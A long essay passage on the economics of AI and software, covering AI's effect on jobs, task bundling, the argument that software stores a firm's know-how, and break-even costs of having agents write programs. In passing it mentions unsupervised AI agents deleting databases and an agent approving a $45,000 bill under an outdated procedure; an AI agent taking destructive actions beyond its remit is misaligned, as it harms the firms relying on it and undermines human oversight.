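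Serôdio finds the same logic in the history of English cloth. Merchants used to hand wool to weavers in their cottages and pay by the piece. A merchant could specify a weight of wool and a price per yard, but it was much harder to write a contract for judging fibre, setting a new machine or training a beginner. Factories replaced this system over several decades, partly because supervisors could show workers how to do these things.

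All of this concerns the choice between employees and contractors, not the choice between people and machines. An AI agent also takes instructions that nobody foresaw, and the firm does not have to agree a wage with it first. If employment is valuable because the firm can decide later what the worker should do, cheap AI offers the same benefit.

Serôdio replies that a firm cannot observe a worker's effort, intentions and judgement, however much intelligence it has, and that the wage relationship lets both sides proceed on trust. He is right that cleverer contracts would not make employment obsolete. But this private information comes with employing people, and it disappears when they leave. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) starts from the premise that workers know things about their own preferences that the firm does not, while machines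 have no private information. A firm could see that difference as a reason to replace workers with machines.

### Programmers

Programming is a good test of the theory because AI is very capable there, firms adopted it fast and few regulations slow them down. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into three parts: deciding what to build, designing and writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. They argue that AI has shrunk the second part and left the other two largely unchanged.

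Their main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With AI agents, developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but made only 30 per cent more releases. A rough calculation gives the same 30 per cent if coding took about 26 per cent of the time needed for a release and became eight times faster while the rest stayed the same. On those assumptions, even instant coding would raise output by only about 36 per cent. An earlier survey of research put coding at between 9 and 61 per cent of developers' time. Lines of code are a poor measure of work done, since agents may write longer programs than people would, so the calculation shows only that this explanation is plausible.

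Employment figures also support this view. Federal Reserve economists found that employment of American software engineers was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at layoffs that employers blamed on AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks firms that report mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. More than 160 companies reported layoffs in the first full year, and none said it was. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms may have reasons not to report automation as a cause, so the slower employment growth is better evidence of AI's effect on jobs than these reports. It also shows that some people already lack jobs they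 would have had without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that better AI alone will not overcome the resistance of the two outer layers. They argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use AI to make it, so the valuable decisions move up a level. They see no limit to this shift because software keeps getting more complex. This may well preserve the work of deciding, but it does not determine how many people do it. The number of engineers depends on demand for software, which they expect to grow a great deal as software gets cheaper.

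Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about delivery rests partly on AI's unreliability, which may be temporary, and partly on a choice they say societies can make even if the technical obstacles go, which is to keep people accountable through law and professional norms. It is hard to know whether competing firms will stick to this when reviewing code is slow and expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the well-publicised cases of unsupervised agents deleting databases as exceptions, but they say nobody has good data on how common poor supervision is.

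Bundling tasks into one job may not protect beginners. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that keeping a bundle together can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. A software team, for example, would keep the senior engineer who makes the decisions and delivers the work but lose the junior who wrote the routine code. Garicano also accepts that AI is disrupting junior careers.

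### If AI does every step better

Suppose AI can also do the fifth step of the O-ring example at 0.99, where the person did it at 0.95. The total is then 0.951 with AI throughout, against 0.913 with the person. The improvement in the other four steps that made human skill more valuable also increases the loss from human mistakes. Replacing the person would have added 0.033 when those steps were at 0.95, and adds 0.038 now that they are at 0.99. The firm also saves the wage. Workers in such jobs could see their pay rise for years and then lose the job quickly. Gans concedes something close to this when he writes that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible. A weaker human might still be worth employing to catch errors that the AI misses, but only until a second AI catches more of them.

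The cost of handovers between AI and people can lead firms to replace workers even sooner. The Hangzhou firm kept its human agents because these handovers were expensive. If the AI learned to handle the awkward calls, the firm could avoid that expense by giving it every call.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that this can happen while people are still better at some steps. In their model, a person checks the AI's work only at the end of a run of AI steps, so a longer run takes no longer to check. Suppose an agent matches the varnish bill, and a clerk needs five minutes to check whatever it hands over. The matching passes 95 per cent of the time, and the agent starts again when it fails. The clerk can write to the supplier in four minutes. The agent could write the letter too, but only 80 per cent of its letters are good enough. If the letter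 were checked separately, the clerk would spend an average of 6.25 minutes checking until one passed, so writing it would be quicker.

The clerk takes about 9.3 minutes to check the match and then write the letter. If the agent does both steps and the clerk checks once at the end, the run succeeds 76 per cent of the time and the checking takes about 6.6 minutes on average. The firm gives the agent a task the clerk does better, because keeping the clerk in the middle of the process would add a stop.

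Demirer and colleagues found patterns of this kind in records of how people use AI. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than chance would produce. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. These are correlations, and for ordinary occupations the researchers had to use a language model to put the tasks in order, although they got similar results with sequences that practitioners had documented. The findings considerably weaken the defence of bundles, because a person can still do the checking at the end of a run of steps but lose most of the steps before it.

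The cost of accuracy may delay full automation. In the partial-automation model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. Firms then automate only part of the work and leave the doubtful cases to people. This could change if accuracy becomes cheaper.

Responsibility is harder for AI to take over. Garicano uses the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore's idea of residual decision rights, the authority to settle whatever contracts and procedures leave open. When an electrician and a plumber both need the same wall on the same day, somebody has to choose, and people accept the decision more readily from someone who can be blamed, sued or dismissed. AI lacks this accountability. Garicano says it could acquire it in principle, but company registers, professional licences and courts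 took centuries to build, and nothing equivalent exists for AI.

This is a strong reason to keep some people but not many, since a single officer can answer for thousands of payments, as certifying officers in American federal agencies did long before AI. The firm can also be sued for what its software does. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) treat the risk of errors, broken rules and lost reputation as a cost added to the price of AI. In their model, a task goes to AI once that total falls below the equivalent total for a person, who also makes mistakes, falls ill and resigns. The model leaves out who holds formal decision rights, so it cannot settle Garicano's point, but comparing these totals is probably the right approach for most ordinary invoices.

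Trust also protects the owner's job from AI, and perhaps a salesperson's, better than it protects the clerk's. Garicano, following Kenneth Arrow, describes trust as the expectation that the other side will still be around to suffer if it breaks its word. A supplier may extend credit because it has known the furniture maker's owner for 20 years. But people also trust firms, and customers have long withdrawn money from cash machines without knowing anyone at the bank.

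Customers sometimes value human work for its own sake. Garicano cites an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel in which the premium buyers paid for an exclusive good fell by half when a machine had made it. Some buyers may pay extra for a hand-varnished cabinet, but customers don't pay extra to have invoices processed by hand.

People could also keep work because computing power is scarce. Serôdio points out that firms would use limited computing where AI's lead is greatest and leave the remaining tasks to people, even if AI were cheaper at everything. This would keep people employed but not necessarily well paid, and in his version labour's share of output still falls. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), that share falls towards zero in every canonical model of growth once automation is advanced enough. The scarcity argument also weakens as firms build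 more data centres.

Finally, workers are protected by knowledge they have not put into the firm's systems. A colleague may tell a manager something in confidence but refuse to record it, because writing it down would give away a bargaining position. Serôdio reports that workers hide more of what they know when employers tell them that records of their work will train AI. Such knowledge protects workers while the firm needs it and cannot get it any other way. It protects less of the work in firms that have already built much of their know-how into software.

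## The view that software stores how a firm works

When a firm builds its know-how into software, it depends less on the people who used to carry it in their heads. Cheap AI may then threaten those people's jobs while leaving the software as useful as before. Several technology executives and investors made this argument in defence of software after the sell-off of 2026, though most of them expect AI agents to do much of the work.

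Their argument runs as follows:

- A firm consists of more than labour. It also has a purpose, processes that suit its niche, and know-how that its people have built up.
- Software holds part of that know-how and applies it in the same way every time.
- Cheaper labour does not supply the know-how, because a new worker, human or AI, arrives without it.
- Firms therefore still need software when labour is cheap.

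The conclusion also depends on the assumption that nothing else could hold the know-how and apply it as reliably as software does. Defenders of software seldom state this assumption, and it is the easiest part of the argument to doubt.

### Free clerks and the varnish order

Software saves labour, so the argument depends on what else software does. Suppose clerks cost the furniture maker nothing and it hires 1,000 of them to replace its accounting system.

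The clerks would have to agree on the facts. The warehouse accepted 96 drums, the supplier billed 100, and a buyer may since have arranged for the supplier to replace the other four. If each of the 40 people who now log in to the system kept separate notes, 780 pairs of people (40 × 39 ÷ 2) could have notes that disagree. With one shared record, each person only has to check that. A thousand clerks with separate notes would make 499,500 pairs, so adding free labour makes this problem worse.

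The clerks would also have to apply the same rules. If the firm gets 20,000 bills a year and a careful clerk applies the 2 per cent tolerance correctly 99 times in 100, clerks will get about 200 bills wrong, and nobody will know which. A program with the right tolerance makes none of these mistakes. If someone enters the wrong tolerance, the program will repeat the error all year, but an auditor who finds one bad payment can trace the others, and one correction fixes the rule.

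A manager can tell a clerk not to add suppliers, but accounting software can block the clerk from adding them. Software companies want to control AI agents in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan at a ServiceNow event in May was to give every agent an identity, access controls and governance policies. Huang said there that human and AI agents "basically govern the same way". But separating duties works because fraud then needs two dishonest people. Two copies of one AI model may both accept the same forged bill, so giving them separate logins does not make them independent checks.

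Finally, an auditor may want to know who accepted the 96 drums and who released the $19,200. The system records the user and time of each entry, and ordinary users cannot remove those details. Clerks or agents could keep their own records, but an auditor cannot rely much on records that the workers being audited could edit.

Firms did all this on paper for centuries, with bound ledgers, numbered forms and second signatures. However cheap their workers are, firms need a common record and rules that the workers cannot bend. Software keeps the record and enforces the rules faster than paper did, which is a good reason to expect the furniture maker to keep its ledger even if it stops employing clerks. There is much less reason to expect firms to keep a program that helps one person do one task, such as searching documents, because it holds no common record.

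### The replies to the sell-off

Immerman and Rodriguez (2026), in *Good news*, describe application software as "a stored process". They mean that a program is built on opinions about how part of a firm should run, and that these become fixed over years of use until nobody can easily separate them from the firm. The furniture maker's accounting system, for instance, is built on the opinion that whoever orders varnish should not also approve the bill.

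Immerman and Rodriguez think investors wrongly assumed that software companies' value lay in their code. They argue that if customers had been paying for code, open-source programs or cheap programmers in developing countries would have put the big software companies out of business long ago. But those programmers still had to learn how each customer worked, and AI may make that learning cheap as well as the coding.

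Their main example is Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. Once Harvey has learned a firm's templates, its review procedure and a particular partner's memo preferences, a rival cannot quickly reproduce that knowledge, even if code costs nothing. Yet they also expect agents to do much of the work of moving a customer from one vendor to another. These claims are in tension, because an agent that can move a firm's data and settings can probably move a good part of the stored process too.

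Both write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in software companies and discloses that its articles may use information from companies it has funded. They expect old vendors to lose customers to newer ones while the industry grows, a forecast that suits such an investor.

Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, writes for the same firm, which has the same interest in his conclusion. In *Death of Software. Nah* (2026), he argues that "we are nowhere near meeting the demand for what software can do". He notes that people expected the personal computer to eliminate the mainframe and the data centre, but firms connected their PCs to data centres, which multiplied. This argument about the quantity of software would hold even if software stored nothing about how firms work. It also does not establish what the extra software will sell for, because AI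 may write most of it for very little.

Huang compares software with a hand tool such as a screwdriver, which a capable robot would use rather than reinvent. He asked whether a human or a robot would "use tools or reinvent tools", according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools*. He said recent advances in AI concern tool use because tools are "designed to be explicit". A calculator gives the same answer to the same sum every time, but a language model may not.

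Huang supported this with a demonstration in October at an Nvidia conference in Berlin. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋GTC柏林反驳AI终结软件论* (2026), a Chinese report on his speech, describes an AI agent working with engineering software from the French company Dassault Systèmes. The agent adapted the door of a Volkswagen Golf to fit a Tiguan. A simulation revealed a vibration problem, the agent changed the design again, and an engineer reviewed the options and chose one. Huang expects agents to bring such programs more users, and expects software makers to sell specialised agents alongside their programs. Nvidia gave no figures for cost or efficiency in large-scale use.

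The car door example explains why an agent would use a simulator, since something has to calculate how the metal vibrates. The simulator's physics is the same for every carmaker, but an accounting system applies rules particular to one firm, such as the furniture maker's approval limits, and an agent could quickly write a program that applies them. Nobody reinvents the screwdriver because buying one is so much easier. Where AI makes new tools nearly as easy to get as existing ones, the screwdriver comparison no longer settles which a firm will choose.

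Nvidia sells the chips and supporting software that agents run on, so it profits when software companies build agents. It would also sell chips if agents replaced those companies' software outright. Huang therefore has a greater stake in heavy use of AI than in the survival of any particular software vendor, although vendors are among his partners.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, has a more direct stake because his company sells the software. Kelly (2026), in *‘It’s going to make software so much better’*, reported that he and Huang rejected the "SaaSpocalypse" at a Salesforce conference in September. The nickname for the sell-off comes from SaaS (software as a service), which customers rent online. CX Today's *Marc Benioff Maintains “There is No SaaSpocalypse”* describes a case Benioff likes, in which an employee of the entrepreneur David Friedberg used AI coding tools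 to customise Salesforce and had it running in less than a month. Benioff concluded that such tools "make our product better". They may, but they also help a customer's staff build something else, so the case supports the need for software more than the need for Salesforce.

### What a firm knows

Economists were asking where a firm's knowledge resides long before AI. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against the central planning of whole economies. He held that planners could never collect the knowledge they needed, because it exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the minds of different people. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle. He argued that statistics cannot capture this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, so planners would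 have to leave decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot".

His argument poses a problem for defenders of software, because an accounting system also lumps things together. It has a field for the number of drums accepted but none for the driver who always stacks them badly, so the warehouse worker still knows things that the software doesn't record.

Hayek also explained how people can act well on very little information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. Similarly, the furniture maker's accounts show 96 drums, so a clerk can pay the right amount without knowing why four drums leaked. On this reading, software is valuable because it lets people who know different things work together without first sharing everything they know.

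In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm's know-how lies in its routines, the regular ways its people respond to one another, and that a firm retains a routine mainly by carrying it out. Nobody at the furniture maker has to understand all of invoice handling as long as the warehouse, the buyers and the accounts office each respond to the others in the usual way.

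Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a truce between people whose interests conflict. An approval limit of $5,000 may be a compromise between a buyer who wanted speed and a finance director who wanted control. An agent that reads the limit in the software doesn't learn about this conflict, and a manager who replaces the software may revive it. This is a better explanation than the price of code for why firms are slow to change their systems.

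*Organization Capital* (Prescott and Visscher, 1980) treats a firm's accumulated knowledge as an asset. QuantEcon's lecture on the model, also titled *Organization Capital*, defines this asset as the information a firm gathers about its employees, teams and production processes. The firm in the model does not know which new hires suit detailed work and which suit broad duties. It watches them in a trial job, where each observation equals the worker's true aptitude plus random noise, and then gives each worker the job that seems to fit.

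Observing workers more often helps a firm put them in the right jobs. If workers' aptitude varies as much as the noise in each observation, sorting them after one observation puts a quarter of them in the wrong job. Five observations cut that share to 13 per cent, and 20 cut it to 7 per cent. A fast-growing firm has to place people before it has observed them for long, so its costs rise.

Copies of one AI model all have the same aptitudes, so a firm that has tested one copy has tested them all. If agents did the work, the part of organisation capital that consists of knowing each worker's aptitudes would lose most of its value. Prescott and Visscher's other examples, including familiarity with the firm's computer system, knowing whom to ask when something goes wrong, and rapport with buyers and sellers, would keep their value because a new agent lacks them on its first day.

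Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, in *Modeling and Measuring Organization Capital* (2005), used American data and a model of how plants grow as they age to estimate what this asset earns. After subtracting new investment, owners' income from it was more than a third of their income from physical capital. The estimate depends on the model, and it covers everything that makes an older plant more productive, so it gives no separate value for software. In Prescott and Visscher's account, the information is about people and how well they work together. Both works support the claim that a firm is more than the labour it can hire, but neither shows that software stores the rest.

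### Writing it down

A firm has to make its know-how explicit to put it into software. The philosopher Michael Polanyi doubted that anyone could do this completely. In *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, the management researcher Chris Kimble recounts Polanyi's example of a traveller who writes to a friend about a journey. The friend interprets the letter using other experience, and so understands it differently from the traveller. For Polanyi, words, formulae and maps mean nothing without the reader's tacit knowledge. The delivery record of 96 good drums likewise depends on a warehouse worker who can tell a dented drum from a ruined one. Software can store what the worker writes down, but the worker has to judge the drums again at the next delivery.

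Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, complained that economists used "tacit" too loosely. According to Kimble, they argued that people could write down much of what they leave unwritten, and that whether they do depends on the costs and benefits. Much of the cost lies in the codebook, their name for the agreed terms and rules that let one person read what another has recorded. Adding to an existing codebook is fairly cheap, but starting one can be expensive, especially when people disagree about what it should contain.

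Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divide codifying knowledge into building a model, creating a language and writing messages. At the furniture maker, the model is the idea that every purchase has an order, a delivery and a bill. The language includes a definition of "accepted" that the warehouse and the accounts office both use. The 2 per cent tolerance is a message, and AI coding tools have made such messages almost free to write. A firm that buys an accounting system gets a ready-made model and language, which are probably worth more to it than the code. This supports Immerman and Rodriguez on this point.

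The costs continue after the first version. Kimble reports that the economists Patrick Cohendet and Edward Steinmueller think a codebook becomes increasingly worthwhile where the work is stable, but not where people keep renegotiating how to do it. By that test, three-way matching belongs in software, but handling a touchy supplier may not.

Some know-how also gets lost when a firm writes it down. Kimble cites Xerox, the photocopier company, whose early attempts to record know-how covered the official way of doing the work but ignored what staff did in practice, which later turned out to be vital. Writing know-how down also makes it easier for competitors to copy. Cowan and colleagues themselves warned that too much codification can lock an organisation into obsolete ideas.

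### Old rules in old code

Immerman and Rodriguez say that the opinions built into a program "calcify" in use, and they consider this a strength. But a calcified process can be a bad one. Ford saved far more by abolishing the invoice than its managers had expected to save by automating the old procedure. A firm that treats its software as the record of how it works may keep running steps that it should delete.

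Old programs can also keep a rule after everyone who understood it has left. This is the opposite of a case that Cowan and colleagues describe, in which scientists know their written codes so well that they stop consulting them, and an observer mistakes their knowledge for tacit knowledge. The furniture maker's system might hold every bill from one region for three extra days, either because of a fraud in 2009 or because a programmer made a mistake. The software stores the rule but not the reason for it, so a manager cannot tell whether deleting the rule is safe.

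### Know-how outside the software

A firm can keep its know-how in people, in documents or in an agent's instructions. Anthropic's plugins store a firm's methods in files, separate from its accounting software. Such files suit advice that is hard to turn into a strict rule, such as calling a particular supplier before Friday. In *TRACE*, a $45,000 consulting bill went through because the agent's written procedure contained an outdated threshold. A program with the same threshold would also have passed the bill, so the case doesn't show that software stores rules better. Software would have helped if it had refused every payment without procurement's approval, regardless of the agent's instructions.

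*When Code Is Free, What’s Left To Sell?*, from the research firm Forrester, describes a harder test of the argument, based on a man its analyst met in Hong Kong. He is managing director of a 70-person company that makes consumer electronics, and he is using AI agents to replace all his rented business software, including the accounting and customer systems. To build a personnel system, he had his HR manager spend two hours describing to Claude how she handles attendance, leave and new starters. Claude turned the interview into requirements, a coding agent wrote the program, and the firm had a working system 48 hours later. He saves tens of thousands of dollars a month, but values the speed more, because each program fits the way his company works.

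The manager had the know-how in her head, and cheap AI got it from her in an afternoon. This weakens the claim that software vendors hold know-how that a firm could not easily reassemble. But the example supports the rest of the argument, because the know-how went straight back into a program. The director could have had agents handle each leave request from a description of the rules, but he had them write software instead.

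This example covers one company with an unusually keen director, and the analyst does not report how the systems perform after a year. The director never reads the code. Forrester warns that the cost of maintaining code nobody understands builds up unnoticed, and expects larger firms to struggle because few of them clearly understand how their own work gets done. Polanyi's argument also implies that the manager could describe only what came to mind. The software may therefore omit a type of leave that someone takes once in ten years, and the firm will find out when someone asks for it.

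### Which sellers gain from the argument

The Hong Kong firm still runs on software, but it no longer buys it from the same suppliers. Forrester thinks the vendors most likely to lose customers are those that mainly package a simple workflow with a few settings, because someone who can describe the problem clearly might reproduce most of the value in a weekend. Immerman and Rodriguez also list tools that do little more than display data conveniently, and old systems of record whose vendors raise prices every year without improving the product.

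Forrester's example of a safer vendor is Workday, whose personnel software contains employment rules that satisfy auditors in 30 jurisdictions. Employment law is the same for every firm in a country and keeps changing, so it makes sense for one company to follow it on behalf of thousands. But no other customer shares the cost of programming the furniture maker's own habits.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the stored-process argument to defend vendors. The argument starts from what is peculiar to each firm, which is the part a firm now has most reason to program for itself. Vendors have a stronger case for supplying the rules that all their customers share. Harvey plans to hold both kinds of knowledge, which will work only if law firms are content to let a supplier store their particular ways of working.

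Sinofsky accepts that some companies will not survive, and he expects the big changes to take longer than any investor will wait. He lists Lotus, which made the leading spreadsheet program of the 1980s, among the casualties of earlier shifts. Office workers have kept using spreadsheets, mostly Microsoft's.

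## When a program is worth writing if each case can be handled cheaply

The number of cases largely determines whether it is cheaper to have an AI agent handle each one or to have it write a program, as the Hong Kong director did. A program costs money before it has handled any cases, while a clerk or an agent adds to the cost with each one.

### The break-even volume

Let F be the cost of building a program, s the cost of each case the program handles, and a the cost of a case done by labour, whether human or AI. Doing N cases by labour costs N × a, and doing them with the program costs F + N × s. Setting the two totals equal and solving for N gives the break-even volume:

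N* = F / (a − s)

Above N* the program is cheaper. If a is no larger than s, the program never pays.

The lower the wage, the more bills a firm must process before a program pays for itself. Suppose a program to process the furniture maker's bills costs $60,000 to build and 2 cents a bill to run. If a clerk costs $4 a bill, the program breaks even after about 15,100 bills (60,000 ÷ 3.98). At 20,000 bills a year, that takes nine months. If clerks abroad do the work for 50 cents a bill, the program breaks even after 125,000 bills, which takes more than six years. Few managers would wait that long, since the program may be out of date by then.

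Counting mistakes lowers the break-even volume again. Suppose the clerks get 1 per cent of bills wrong, the program gets 0.1 per cent wrong, and each mistake costs $50 to fix. Mistakes then add an average of 50 cents to each bill a clerk handles and 5 cents to each bill the program handles. With clerks who cost 50 cents a bill before mistakes, the break-even volume falls to about 64,500 bills. Even if the clerks worked for nothing, their mistakes would cost enough for the program to pay for itself after about 139,500 bills.

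### When AI does the work and also writes the program

Low wages reduce the cost of handling each case by hand (a) but not the fixed cost of automating (F), because an imported machine costs about the same everywhere, so the break-even volume rises. This suggests that low wages slow automation, but only historical evidence can show whether they have.

Cheap AI also reduces F, the cost of writing the program. Suppose a coding agent cuts the cost of the furniture maker's program to $2,000, and an agent can handle a bill directly for 20 cents. The break-even volume is then about 11,100 bills, which is lower than with the $4 clerk even though labour is 20 times cheaper. If F, a and s then all fall tenfold, the break-even volume stays the same because the factors of ten cancel.

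A lower F also makes small programs worthwhile. Martin Alderson, a software developer, imagines a firm that runs important processes on spreadsheets. If an agency quotes $50,000 to turn a spreadsheet into a proper application, the firm converts only the essential ones, but at $5,000 it would convert many more. At these illustrative prices, with a saving of $3.98 a case, the break-even volume falls from about 12,600 cases to 1,260.

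However, the three costs may not fall together. F includes the time people spend describing the rules, testing the program and taking responsibility for it. The AI's share of F is already small. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) puts the average cost of converting a written procedure into an enforced workflow at under $3. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that coding agents mainly reduce the cost of development, while governance, quality assurance and security oversight still take a lot of human work.

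Suppose $1,950 of the $2,000 pays for people and $50 pays for AI. If AI prices fall tenfold, F hardly changes, but the break-even volume rises almost tenfold. Cheap AI with expensive human checkers raises the break-even volume, just as cheap clerks do when the machine is imported.

But people may also have to check the agent's work. If a clerk reviews one bill in 50 at $4 per review, that adds an average of 8 cents per bill. A tester can check a program's rule once and rely on it for later bills, while an agent that works out each bill afresh needs checking for as long as it is used. The table uses invented figures and assumes nobody samples the program's output.

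| Situation | F | a | s | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes the program and could do the work | $2,000 | $0.20 | $0.02 | 11,100 |
| All three costs fall tenfold | $200 | $0.02 | $0.002 | 11,100 |
| AI prices fall tenfold, people's time costs the same | $1,955 | $0.02 | $0.002 | 108,600 |
| As above, and a clerk checks one agent case in 50 | $1,955 | $0.10 | $0.002 | 19,900 |

Mistakes make up more of the total cost as the work gets cheaper. If an agent errs on 1 per cent of bills and a program on 0.1 per cent, the agent's extra mistakes add 45 cents a bill. That is more than twice the 18 cents that separates their running costs, and it lowers the break-even volume in the first row to about 3,200. These error rates are assumed, and agents' rates on real processes may differ.

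### Measured costs of agents and the code they write

Several groups measured these costs in 2026. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to three everyday requests in a simulated set of phone apps. One was to move an alarm and switch off the others. An agent carried out each kind of request 14 to 17 times with different data. A second agent, running on the same model, then read the records of those runs and wrote a program.

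The programs succeeded on all 30 new requests and the agent on 29. The median run cost $0.000023 and took 0.6 seconds with a program, compared with $0.002276 (98 times as much) and 46 seconds with the agent. Each program cost between 6 and 13 cents to build, including the recorded runs, and paid for itself after 31 to 50 uses.

The test was fairly easy for the programs, because every wording in the new requests had also appeared in the recorded ones. Programs written from a single recorded run failed on six of ten alarm requests and eight of ten requests to delete songs. The costs also exclude human labour. If someone spent one hour checking a program, at a hypothetical $40, the highest of the three break-even volumes would rise from 50 uses to about 18,000.

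In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler job, turning a request into a correctly completed instruction to a piece of software. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, while having a model do the job took 552 per case, so the program used fewer tokens after about 17 cases. Their count, too, covers only the AI.

Building a program can also fail. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through an application's screens as a person would. Nine of 20 attempts to turn such work into a program failed. The successful programs paid for themselves after 2 to 16 uses, not counting the recorded runs they were built from. With one of the three models tested, the typical failed attempt cost 6.6 times as much as the typical success, partly because the failures were on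 the harder tasks.

A firm should therefore include the cost of failed attempts in F. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the firm can expect 1/p − 1 failures before the first success. When half of all attempts fail and a failure costs six times as much as a success, the expected cost of a working program is seven times the cost of a successful attempt, so the break-even volume is also seven times as high.

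Ming and colleagues built a rule that writes a program only when past demand suggests it will save money, and caps total spending. They simulated it on four real work logs, including the purchasing log of the Dutch paint company. On that log, using an agent for everything cost 39 to 60 per cent more than following the rule. On a hospital log the rule saved nothing. Across the four logs, building a program at every opportunity and retrying after each failure cost three to five times as much as the rule. The simulations used costs borrowed from phone and desktop tasks, but they suggest that a purchasing office repeats its work often enough for programs to pay for themselves.

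The program may also do the work less well. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents millions of cases at once and a budget far too small to consider each one individually, so they had to write a program or train a small model. One task was to judge how well products matched shoppers' searches across 2.6 million pairs. Anthropic's Opus 5 did it for $26.28, compared with an estimated $17,273 for using the model on every pair, but kept about 82 per cent of the score it got by judging pairs individually.

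Whether the cheap solution is a bargain depends on how much a mistake costs. Case-by-case work would have cost about two-thirds of a cent per pair, so if the cheap solution made one extra mistake in every ten pairs, it would be the worse choice if a mistake cost more than about 7 cents. A shop can probably tolerate a poor search result, but the furniture maker cannot tolerate a wrong payment as easily. In 48 of the 60 runs, the quality also fell clearly below what the same model achieved case by case, and eight runs used up their budget without delivering the required answers.

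Once an agent has done a job correctly, code can repeat the result more reliably than written instructions can. *FlashScript* (2026) reports that on 120 office-analytics tasks, programs built from successful runs gave correct results every time. An agent following instructions distilled from an earlier run gave varying results and used about 70 times as many input tokens.

### Upkeep, changing rules and the case for waiting

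*Agentic Compilation* (2026) counts the AI's cost of writing a program once, however often the program runs. That is right only while everything the program depends on stays the same. *SKILL.nb* (2026) points out that reusable automations, like other software, need versions, tests, repairs and eventually retirement, and that websites in particular can change without warning and break a program that clicks through them.

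To account for upkeep, a firm can work out the break-even volume per year. A program that lasts T years and costs m a year to maintain has to handle at least (F/T + m) / (a − s) cases every year. If the $2,000 program lasts four years and costs $1,500 a year to maintain, the furniture maker needs about 11,100 bills every year to break even, which is as many as it needed in total without upkeep. A firm with 5,000 bills a year would save $900 on them and spend $1,500 on upkeep, so it would never recover the $2,000.

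A program is least worth writing when its rules change often. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) describes an expense-approval program whose developers had settled details that the written procedure left open, such as whether an expense equal to the limit falls within it. They made these corrections only in the program. When the company changes the limit to $300 and AI regenerates the program from the procedure, the corrections disappear and the developers have to make them again. The cost of maintaining the automation can soon exceed its benefit.

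If each rewrite costs $300 and the program saves 18 cents a case, a rule has to stay the same for about 1,700 cases to pay for the rewrite. When a rule changes, an agent that reads the procedure each time needs only an edited sentence, though it may interpret an unclear sentence differently from day to day. Good programmers avoid many rewrites by storing limits as settings that a manager can change, but a new kind of rule, such as a requirement that procurement review certain bills, still needs a rewrite.

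If programs will be cheaper tomorrow, the programmer Kent Beck asks, "why not just wait until the cost goes to zero?" The answer depends on how much a firm loses while it waits. If the $60,000 program will cost $30,000 next year and clerks cost $4 a bill, the furniture maker would give up $79,600 of savings on a year's bills to save $30,000, so it should build now. If clerks cost 50 cents a bill, it would give up only $9,600, so it should wait. If the program costs $2,000 today and saves 18 cents a bill, even getting it free next year would not make up for the $3,600 lost in the meantime. Beck gives a similar reply: when an experiment costs almost nothing, people often give in to the urge to try it now.

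### Programs for routine cases, agents for the rest

A firm can use different methods for different cases. In *PreAct* (2026), a program handles a familiar task and checks the screen as it goes. If a check fails, perhaps because the application has changed, a full agent finishes the task and writes a new program from what it did.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Microsoft, where a system handles tens of thousands of cloud-network faults a month. An AI agent investigates each new kind of fault. After at least ten successful runs that follow much the same steps, the system makes those steps fixed and uses AI only to interpret information. After 50 more successes and a human review, plain code can take over. When a firmware update changed an output format and broke one of the programs, the system used AI again to read the new format, then returned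 to plain code after a run of successes.

At launch, agents handled essentially every fault. Eight months later, plain code handled 45 per cent, a mixture of code and AI handled 30 per cent, and agents handled 25 per cent. The cost per fault fell by more than 70 per cent while the number of faults doubled, so the total bill fell by at least 40 per cent. Malik's token figures are consistent with this. At the midpoints of his ranges, an agent run uses about 30,000 tokens, a mixed run 3,000 and a code run none, so the average fell to 8,400 tokens per fault, or 72 per cent less than at launch. On those figures, the exceptions that still went to agents, a quarter of all faults, used almost nine-tenths of the tokens.

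This evidence comes from one system, described by a member of the team responsible for it, with no comparison group. It is also more relevant to a business with many recurring faults than to one where most problems are new.

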